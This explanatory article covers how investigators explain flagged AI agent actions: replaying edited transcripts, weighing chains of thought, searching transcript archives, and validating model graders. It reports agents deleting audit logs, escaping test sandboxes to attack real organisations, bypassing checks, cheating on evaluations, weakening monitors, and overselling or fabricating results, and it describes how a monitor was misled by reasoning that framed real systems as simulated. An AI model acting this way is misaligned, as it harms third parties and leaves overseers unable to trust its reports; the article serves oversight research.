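# Explaining why an AI agent took a flagged action: transcript search, counterfactual replay and usage analysis

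## What an agent transcript records and what it means to explain an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. The model works in a loop. It receives instructions, usually writes some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, and issues a tool call, which is a command to outside software. The software returns a result, the model reads it along with what came before, and the loop repeats until the model says the task is finished or someone stops it. The transcript is the ordered record of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and messages.

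A flagged action is one that a person, a monitoring program or a security alert has marked as needing explanation. The agent may have done something it should not have done, or may only appear to have. Investigators usually start from the transcript. In the invented transcript below, a company has given an agent access to a server named reports-2.

1. An engineer writes that the nightly sales report keeps failing and asks the agent to get it running before 18:00.
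2. The agent runs the report. The tool result is an error: the disk is full.
3. The agent lists the largest folders and finds 410 gigabytes of audit logs, the files that record who did what on the server.
4. It opens a text file in that folder. One line reads: "On test machines you can switch logging off to save space."
5. In its chain of thought the agent writes that this looks like a test machine, that nobody needs the logs, and that clearing them will fix the report in time.
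6. It switches off audit logging and deletes the logs. The report runs. A security alert goes off, because reports-2 is not a test machine.

The transcript contains the exact command that deleted the logs, shows that the line about test machines came before the deletion, and includes no instruction to touch the logs. Its six steps don't show what the deleted files contained, whether the engineer would have agreed, or how the calculation inside the model turned all this text into a delete command. And because a model normally picks its words partly at random, the transcript records only one of many continuations the same model could have produced from the same point.

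The saved history may also differ from the input the model received. On long tasks, the surrounding software often trims old tool results or, in a step known as compaction, replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary so that the agent can keep working. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026), warns that replaying the full transcript will not reproduce an action if the model never received the full transcript, and advises teams to store exactly what they sent to the model. If the engineer had mentioned that morning that reports-2 serves customers, and compaction had dropped the remark, an investigator reading the complete log would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

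Rerunning the incident requires a record of the agent's environment as well as the messages. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay that argues for investigating the causes of such actions, recommends that companies also keep snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live external services, which will have changed since the incident. The essay suggests having a language model imitate the missing tool results.

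### What "why" can mean

Asking why the agent deleted the logs can mean several things, and answering one question can leave the others open. The simplest question is what happened. To answer it, an investigator reads the transcript and compares it with the server's own records. Another is how often it happens, which requires either rerunning the same situation or searching many transcripts. A search is limited by its recall, the share of all true cases that it finds. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), acknowledges the criticism that researchers in this area find alarming behaviour by deliberately looking for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear.

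There is also the trigger, which is the information in the history that made the action more likely. In the invented case, the line about test machines is the obvious candidate, and the deadline is another.

The model's beliefs are harder to establish and often matter more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knew that it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent set on subversion would find a way around it. The action alone is rarely enough to tell which of the two occurred. The essay describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing planted defamatory material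 about the company and made up other results in their place. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had treated the material as an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

Biased reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute calls "motivated reasoning", falls between honest error and knowing harm. It means reading evidence selectively so that it favours continuing. The invented agent may have done this when it took a general remark about test machines as a sign that it was on one. Words like "knew" and "took to be true" need some care, since a model may hold a judgement at one point in the text and not at another. The essay therefore counts any simple, easily described factor as a motivation if it helps to explain the model's behaviour across many contexts.

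By that definition, a single transcript cannot establish a general tendency. The essay describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work, but many old errors blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check without fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators reasoned that if the model was avoiding effort, this rate should fall smoothly as they left it fewer errors to fix, and it did. When they asked the model about the same situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

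A separate question is what in training produced a tendency. Outsiders can seldom answer it because they would need the training data and earlier versions of the model.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Questions about triggers have one great advantage, which is that investigators can experiment. Resampling means running the model again, many times, from a chosen point in a transcript. Counterfactual replay is resampling after changing part of the transcript, to see whether the action becomes more or less frequent. Write *A* for the flagged action, *h* for the original history up to the chosen point and *h′* for the edited history. The effect of the edit is

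$$\Delta = P(A \mid h') - P(A \mid h)$$

that is, the probability of the action after the edited history minus its probability after the original one. A negative number means that the edit made the action rarer. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so investigators estimate each one by the share of reruns in which the action occurs. With made-up counts for reports-2, resampling from just after the agent has read the text file in step 4:

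| History given to the model | Reruns that delete the logs | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 of 100 | – |
| Without the line about test machines | 21 of 100 | −41 points |
| Without the 18:00 deadline | 58 of 100 | −4 points |
| With an added rule: never delete audit logs | 0 of 100 | −62 points |

The original history also needs a hundred reruns to establish a baseline. The incident itself is only one sample, and the agent deleting the logs once is consistent with a true rate of 62% or of 3%. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed agent runs, includes a similar baseline in its score. It replaces one action in a run, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the task now succeeds. It then subtracts the result of a "placebo", in which the agent's original action goes through the same restore-and-continue procedure with fresh samples. Without the placebo, a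 run that would have recovered by luck anyway would count as a repair.

Small samples can mislead. Suppose an investigator reruns each version five times and sees three deletions with the original and one with the edit. The estimated change is −40 points, close to the −41 in the table. But if the edit had no effect and the true deletion rate were 40% for both versions, a drop at least that large would still appear in about one comparison in six. With a hundred reruns of each version, the 95% margin around −41 is roughly 12 points either way, so the line about test machines clearly matters. The margin around the −4 for the deadline is about 14 points, so the deadline may have no effect.

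Published sample sizes vary. *Thought Branches* (2025) drew 100 continuations for each sentence of reasoning studied. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator edit prompts and measure the change in a behaviour over 30 responses per prompt. Thirty responses are enough to detect a large effect, but when both rates are near one half, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 25 percentage points.

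An investigator also has to decide what counts as the action and how far ahead to look. The documentation for a replay tool from the security company Dreadnode distinguishes between sending the identical request to the model many times, with no tools running and no files changing, and replaying a turn with the tools live. The first, simpler method shows how much the next step varies, but not whether an agent that hesitates now will delete the logs four steps later.

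A model grader, a language model instructed to classify transcripts, actions or answers, usually does the labelling. Graders make errors, which is a good reason to report the difference between conditions. A grader that is somewhat too strict will be too strict in both conditions, so much of the error cancels. Anthropic, which relied heavily on graders in its 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its Claude models, has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates.

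An edit can have a large, well-measured effect on an action without showing why the agent originally took it. Adding the rule in the table stops every deletion, which is useful to an engineer looking for a fix. But the original history contained no such rule, so this result doesn't explain why the agent deleted the logs. Removing the line about test machines is closer to a test of the original cause, because that line was in the original history. The agent still deletes the logs in 21 of 100 reruns without the line, however, so it can't be the only cause.

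*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three ways such edits can go wrong, all possible here. Two cues may be redundant, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both changes a lot. The edit may be incomplete, for example if a folder name further up still contains the word "test". Or it may have a side effect. An investigator who replaces the line with "this machine serves customers" has removed one cue and added a warning, and cannot tell which change affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic describes another problem with starting mid-transcript. The model may continue bad behaviour simply because the earlier steps contain it.

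### What a stated reason is worth

In step 5 the agent wrote down a reason. Investigators would need to do far less resampling if they could take such statements at face value, and researchers have worked hard to find out when they can.

The best-known test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an agent's message to its user is much weaker evidence than its reasoning text.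 The exact figures are uncertain, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

A model can use a hint without any reasoning, but an agent on a long task often needs to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and keeps writing.

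Two experiments from October 2026 bear on each half of that. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave small agents a set of files whose locks flipped during the task. The agents were told when a lock flipped, but not whether the file was now locked. When the model Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agents followed it even though it conflicted with their own history. So in this setting the written reasoning steers the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted an agent in a simple grid maze at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about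 halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Both results come from small models in toy settings, and they are compatible. Reasoning can affect an action even if the sentence announcing the decision comes after the decision is made, and even if the reasoning omits what influenced it. The agent on reports-2 may have deleted the logs because it had written "this looks like a test machine", and may have written that because the deadline was close and the logs were in the way.

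The chain of thought is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But this advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

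Investigators can also question the model by cutting a saved transcript at some point, inserting a follow-up question and sampling the answer. Anthropic found that wording matters, since "What's going on?" often got a different reply than asking directly whether the model was on the real internet. The company still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, arguing that researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Karvonen and colleagues argue that because the true causes of a behaviour are usually unknown, a good explanation is one that helps predict what the model will do when someone changes the input. Their standard is safer for claims about triggers, because investigators can see when a prediction fails but not when a plausible answer is false. *Model Incrimination* combines the two approaches by using the chain of thought to form hypotheses,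 testing them with edits, and relying on agreement between independent experiments. Anthropic learned that such checks were needed when it withdrew an initial explanation based on what its models said they believed.

Most of the detailed public investigations concern tests and companies' internal use; companies have published little about incidents among customers. The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment, for example, all occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test, complicates the explanation of actions in such settings. An agent that makes no attempt to hide a bad action may be acting in good faith, or may have concluded that nothing around it is real. Frequencies measured in tests are also a poor guide to other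 settings. For example, a rate measured when the instructions tell the model to attack is weak evidence of how often an office agent will delete its employer's logs.

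## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The methods described so far start from a transcript that someone has already selected. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, nobody noticed at the time, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts. Its first two searches found four incidents, and a third, much wider search found no others as serious.

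### The July review and the batch it missed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start checking, two days later, whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. On the first day Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs were of the same test and attacked the same company, so they counted as one incident.

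To disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides as it goes what to look for and which files to open. This method can search a large, untidy archive quickly, but it may miss some files. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed. Those runs had also had internet access. Anthropic scanned them and found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, earlier than the other three.

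Anthropic scanned this batch only after finding it in August, which suggests that the July search never opened the fourth incident's transcript, rather than opening it and misjudging it. If so, a complete list of the affected runs would have helped, but a more careful reader would not. In SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentator advises companies that buy AI tests to ask whether the evaluator could identify which runs used a faulty setup if it discovered the error months later. The column adds that Irregular, the company that built the tests, traced its customers' public disclosures to a single underlying issue. With a record of each run's configuration, Anthropic could have listed the affected runs without having to infer them from the transcripts.

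### A cheap scan followed by a careful reading

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, lists the main contents as all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, training exercises, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Most of this is testing and training rather than work for customers.

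The search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the open internet. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

The work is split into stages to save money. A program can look for web addresses in a transcript for almost nothing, but a language model has to process the text, which can be long. Each of the runs behind the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If Claude could read a transcript for ten cents, an invented price, reading all 481 million would cost $48 million, and reading only the flagged ones would cost $920,000. The drawback is that Claude never sees the transcripts that the first stage drops.

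The first stage can drop a real case if the transcript doesn't show that the agent used the internet. For example, an agent might run a previously saved script that contacts an outside server but prints only the word "done", so the transcript may show no address. The same could happen if the agent connects through a relay inside the company's network, or if compaction has replaced the tool result that showed the access with a summary. The scan also covers only one route to harm. The invented agent on reports-2 could delete every audit log in the company without going online, and a search for internet access would not be designed to find that.

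In the second stage, the reader has the evidence but may fail to recognise it. The reasoning in these transcripts often describes real systems as part of a simulation, and a model that reads it may treat that description as true. Anthropic saw this happen with a different tool, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reviews agents' work afterwards. Anthropic ran the monitor on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It flagged only around 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

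Removing the reasoning from every transcript could make the search miss other incidents. The same monitor would probably have missed another incident if the model had not realised what it had done and written about it. A cautious search might therefore have Claude read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning. The wide search did identify the Mythos 5 incident, so its reader can't have been as easily persuaded as the monitor, at least in that case.

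Making Claude more suspicious when it reads transcripts raises recall but also produces more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, staff would have 9,200 harmless transcripts to check. Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse are an extreme example of this tradeoff. They would have blocked all three incidents the company reported in July, but they react to the opening instructions, which tell the model to attack something, so a search built on them would flag practically every capture-the-flag exercise in the archive.

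### How much four rediscoveries prove

The recall of the whole search is the product of three shares:

$$R = c \times r_1 \times r_2$$

Here *c* is the share of all incidents whose transcripts are in the collection, *r*₁ is the share of those that the first stage passes on, and *r*₂ is the share of those passed on that Claude recognises. The three shares are multiplied together, so if each is 90%, the search finds only 73% of incidents. In July the problem was apparently a low *c*, and widening the collection was the right response, though it does not improve *r*₁ or *r*₂.

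Finding the four known incidents again is useful evidence about *r*₁ and *r*₂. If the search had missed one, Anthropic would have known that something was wrong. But four cases are too few to measure recall well. Even if they were a random draw from all the incidents in the collection, finding all four would be compatible with a recall of only 47%, because a search with that recall would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

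The four incidents were also not a random sample. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by one company, after a misconfiguration left internet access open, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wide search. Earlier searches had already found them, so they are probably among the easier cases. An incident of another kind, such as one in a training exercise where the agent never mentions the internet, could be much harder to find, and rediscovering these four is little evidence that the search would find it.

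The reported result also covers only cases of "similar or worse severity". There could be any number of milder cases, and whether a case meets the threshold depends on someone's judgement of how bad it was.

### Random checks and planted cases

An obvious way to check the first stage is to read a random sample of the transcripts that it dropped. Suppose staff read 3,000 of them carefully and find no incident. If a share *p* of the dropped transcripts contained one, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

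$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

So staff could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of the dropped transcripts contain an incident. This would be a good result for a common behaviour, but the first stage dropped about 472 million transcripts, so the clean sample alone can't exclude some 472,000 missed incidents. That many is implausible for other reasons.

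Reading more transcripts improves the check very slowly. If the first stage had missed ten incidents, staff would have to read about 122 million dropped transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had missed only one, they would have to read 95% of the dropped transcripts. The check works better on the 9.2 million transcripts that reached Claude, but finding no misses in 3,000 of them would still allow for up to about 9,200 in the full set, compared with four known incidents.

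Recall is hard to measure here because it is the share of true cases that the search finds, and a random sample of this archive will almost certainly contain no true cases. Investigators can instead add transcripts that are known to contain an incident, run the whole search as usual, and count how many of them it finds. If the search finds 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that its recall for such cases is at least 95%.

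Planting copies of the four known incidents would repeat a test that the search has already passed. A useful set would vary the features that each stage relies on. Some transcripts would contain no web address, some would include confident reasoning that everything is fake, and in some the harm would take up a few lines of a very long run (the Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions). Investigators could make them by editing real transcripts or by letting agents misbehave in a closed copy of a network, though artificial incidents might be easier to spot than genuine ones.

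Planting a transcript in the finished collection tests the two reading stages, but it can't reveal a gap in the collection, since the investigators put the transcript there themselves. To test for the kind of gap that opened in July, they would have to save the planted transcripts where ordinary runs are stored and check whether they turn up in the search.

Official advice in the United States has moved in a similar direction. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend red-teaming monitors by having both people and AI systems deliberately try to get past them. They also suggest placing canaries in test environments to detect agents that have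 gone outside their intended bounds. A canary is a decoy that sets off an alert when something touches it, so detection doesn't depend on someone reading the right transcript months later.

### The UK institute's scan of past tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began its search after an alert on 28 July 2026, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts, and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of them. At that rate of 8%, a random sample of 50 runs would almost certainly have included a case. Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000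 messages, so reviewing them still took a lot of work.

The institute's post also announces an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour, but gives no figures. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the audit has covered around 40,000 transcripts so far, with close to four million messages. Neither account gives the outcome, so the audit can't yet be used as evidence that the July behaviour was new. The past transcripts average about 100 messages each, compared with about 1,700 for the 122 runs. If agents tend to misbehave late in long and frustrating tasks, many of the past transcripts gave them little opportunity to do so, and finding nothing would be weaker evidence than the total suggests.

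Random checks are more useful for a collection of this size than for Anthropic's. If a random sample of 3,000 transcripts contained no missed cases, there could still be up to about 40 among all 40,000. Sorting the transcripts is harder, however. Anthropic could use internet access as a warning sign because the tests behind its incidents should have had none. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its cyber tests, so web addresses would also appear in runs where the agent did nothing wrong, and a scanner has to judge what the agent did and to whom.

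The institute helped to build *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' tool for this kind of work. It offers scanners that match text patterns and scanners that use a language model, and it can split transcripts that are too long for a model to read at once. Users can check a scanner's verdicts against human labels, and NIST describes designing and validating a scanner as a process that evaluators repeat. For rare incidents, somebody first has to find enough true examples to label. Anthropic and the institute could help each other with this. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which gives the institute a real incident that it didn't use to design its scanners, and the institute's ten runs could give Anthropic examples that it didn't use to design its own.

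## Docent: searching and clustering transcripts with a language model

Anthropic could start its search by looking for a web address in a transcript that should have had none. Many questions about agents can't be answered by searching for specific text. For example, no particular text marks the runs in which an agent exaggerated what it had done, so a person or a model has to read and judge each transcript. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit lab Transluce, uses language models to do this for thousands of transcripts.

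### How a question becomes a list of matches

Docent's home page, *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, lists three ways to load transcripts. Users can add a tracing library to the agent's code to record each model call as it happens. They can also upload log files from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, or write their own import script. Docent accepts only text and stores each run with metadata such as the model's name and the score.

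The user then asks a question in ordinary words, usually through a coding agent such as Claude Code. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the coding agent turns the question into a short program with two kinds of step. A query step filters or groups runs by their metadata, for example to select the runs that passed their tests. A reading step sends each selected run, in a separate call, to a model grader with a written rubric that defines what to look for. By default the grader doesn't see the metadata, so a run's score can't influence it.

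The grader answers in a fixed format, which typically has one field for "match" or "no match" and another for an explanation. The grader cites passages from the transcript in the explanation so that a person can check them.

To cluster the matches, a query step gathers the explanations into one list, and one more model call sorts them into, say, five to ten groups. The sorting model reads only these short explanations, so it can't use anything the first grader left out. To count the runs in each group, the user can add another reading step in which a grader must assign every run to one of the groups.

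The whole plan appears on a web page, and users can set Docent to wait for their approval before it runs any reading step. To refine a rubric, they read some of the results, ask the coding agent for changes and run the plan again. Docent reuses the results of any step that hasn't changed.

Transluce introduced this design in June 2026 because coding agents that analyse transcripts may misread data or pick examples that suit a story, and users can't tell this from the final answer (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). In the earlier version, users typed a rubric into an editor, an assistant helped refine it, and Docent clustered the matches. Transluce keeps these functions for people with existing rubrics but no longer recommends them as the main way to use Docent.

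A leading question can still distort the result. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't one. It advises users to have the grader measure something in each transcript separately, such as time spent exploring files, and then to compare the numbers themselves.

### From "overselling" to a rate

Transluce has published its work on one such question, from the first idea to the final count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions of real work from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own staff. While reading sessions, the investigators noticed agents suggesting that their work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. The investigators called this overselling.

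That description is too loose for a grader to apply consistently. For example, it leaves unclear whether "all done" counts if one minor test never ran, or if the agent admits this three turns later. Claude Fable expanded the description into a full rubric, and the investigators rewrote parts of it by hand. Under the rubric, the grader collects the agent's claims about its work, checks them against the evidence in the transcript and screens out exceptions such as clearly labelled estimates. A later correction doesn't cancel an earlier false claim. A caveat counts only if it names the specific gap, so a general invitation to report problems doesn't excuse an unrun test suite.

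The rubric also contains worked examples. In one, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a planned feature, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a specific choice for each question and saved the list as the user's decisions. The confused user asked where the answers had come from. Making up the answers counts as severe because the agent had no basis for any of them. In a milder example, an agent listed a menu link as verified on a page it couldn't see without logging in.

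The investigators tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked severe verdicts by hand, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the rubric. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, which led to more revisions. They chose Claude Opus 5 as the final grader. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions (about 86) and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions.

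These checks mainly targeted false alarms, so the severe cases are probably mostly real, but the grader may have missed others. The gap between the two collections is also hard to interpret because both the users and the tasks differed. The same study also measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its own work without permission. The grader found severe cases in 1.9% of public sessions, but almost half of those cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agents to break.

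### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study found

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used the earlier version of Docent to look for behaviour that test scores don't show. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the grader, to examine 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

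In eight cases on AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, an agent found the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one of these answers on Hugging Face but carried on without using it, so counting every discovery as cheating would overstate the problem. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published research by running its code, some couldn't get the code to work and put in plausible numbers instead. In TAU-bench's simulated airline bookings, agents charged the wrong credit card, and one spent $2,010 for a customer with a budget of $1,000. TAU-bench scores that agent zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

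Docent also revealed that the example conversations given to the TAU-bench agent included questions from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the scores from these runs, which had cost about $1,000, leaving 1,634 transcripts for their main analysis of failures. The booking mistakes come from this faulty setup. They show that agents can make such mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often a properly configured agent would.

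People then checked three of the grader's rubrics. They read between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts for each and found that the grader was right in 87%, 94% and 100% of them. The 100% figure comes from 31 transcripts, so the true figure could be as low as about 91%. None of the three rubrics was about cheating, so the evidence for the shortcuts is the individual transcripts, which the paper reproduces in part. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases the grader had missed, because false negatives are much harder to find in transcripts this long.

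### Checking a grader against people

A fuller check also covers transcripts that the grader didn't flag. In an invented example, a grader checks 500 randomly chosen transcripts for agents that deleted files without permission, and people label the same transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | People say yes | People say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 18 | 6 | 24 |
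| Grader doesn't flag it | 12 | 464 | 476 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases that were flagged, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Measuring precision requires reading only the 24 flagged transcripts, but measuring recall also requires searching the other 476 for the 12 misses.

The grader and the people agree on 482 of the 500 transcripts, or 96.4%. This sounds excellent, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, if each side gave the same number of yeses and noes at random:

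$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.964 - 0.898}{1 - 0.898} \approx 0.65$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kapoor and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on one AssistantBench rubric. That is high, but the two models could be agreeing because they make the same mistakes.

The raw count of flags is also wrong, because the grader flags 24 cases where people find 30. If it flagged 480 transcripts in a larger collection with the same error rates, the best estimate of the true number would be 480 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 600. But precision falls when the behaviour is rarer. If 0.6% of transcripts contained a real case instead of 6%, the grader would still raise about as many false alarms, and only about 22% of its flags would be correct. Precision measured on a sample with many real cases can therefore greatly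 overstate precision in ordinary use.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends having several people label matters of judgement, such as how harmful an action was, and suggests that they shouldn't know what result the researchers expect.

Their paper works through an example in Inspect Scout, the tool the UK institute helped build. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on capture-the-flag exercises, and some transcripts showed them refusing to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the investigators wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. At first the model sometimes continued the exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so they had to clarify its instructions.

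The scanner achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 labelled samples. When the investigators reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was impossible, and they had to widen their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. The definition behind the labels may therefore still need work even when the scanner matches the labels almost perfectly.

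### Cheating attempts in the UK institute's cyber tests

The institute has also used a model grader to count cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive. For example, if the task is to hack a target, it is cheating to break into the machine that runs the test.

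The grader labelled whole transcripts and individual actions. Every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate of cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

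AISI revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand. AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the grader may miss some attempts, but false alarms raise the count, so this holds only if they are rarer than misses. The cases staff had already found may also be easier to detect than the rest, as with Anthropic's four known incidents. NIST had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported from its own transcript search, which largely removes false alarms but not the risk of missing harder cases.

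Asking the models about their attempts to cheat would have been a poor substitute for this search. They didn't reliably admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't discuss the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action, because it decides how much to reason at each step.

### Why a cluster doesn't give a cause

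A cluster shows what a group of transcripts have in common. To explain an action, an investigator also needs to know whether the action would have been less frequent without that feature. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that recovered from an error were roughly 1.5 to 3 times as likely to complete the task. Recovering may have helped them, but the same pattern would appear if those agents had easier tasks or stronger models.

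Sometimes the way a rubric defines an error creates the correlation with failure. On AssistantBench, the grader found an "environmental barrier", such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed runs and only 2% of successful ones. But the rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, which had almost no chance of succeeding. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish whether fixing an error would have led to success. Testing this would have required replaying each run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which was beyond their computing budget.

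Another published use of Docent compares two OpenAI coding models. A summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench and timed out in 49% of runs, while GPT-5 Codex timed out in 29%. Transluce attributes the lower score to the timeouts. This is plausible, but an agent that times out may have been close to a solution or stuck. Rerunning those tasks with a longer limit would show how many GPT-5.1 Codex could have solved.

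Cluster names can make this harder to see. One of Transluce's sample prompts tells the model to explain why it thinks the failures it found were decisive, so a cluster's name may contain a theory about the cause. Suppose a company collects 40 transcripts in which agents like the one on reports-2 deleted logs, and the model puts 35 of them in a cluster called "deadline pressure". All 35 may mention a deadline, but if nine in ten of all the company's transcripts do, chance alone would produce about that many. In the invented replays on reports-2, removing the deadline made little or no difference.

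## Clio: studying use in bulk without reading conversations

A Docent user who doubts a match can open the transcript and read it. AI companies can't read their customers' conversations as freely, because people put medical questions, business plans and passwords into them. Anthropic built Clio to study these conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the results, which were the first published in-depth analysis of a major AI assistant's own traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have since described broadly similar systems, and Anthropic has renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights.

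### From conversations to clusters

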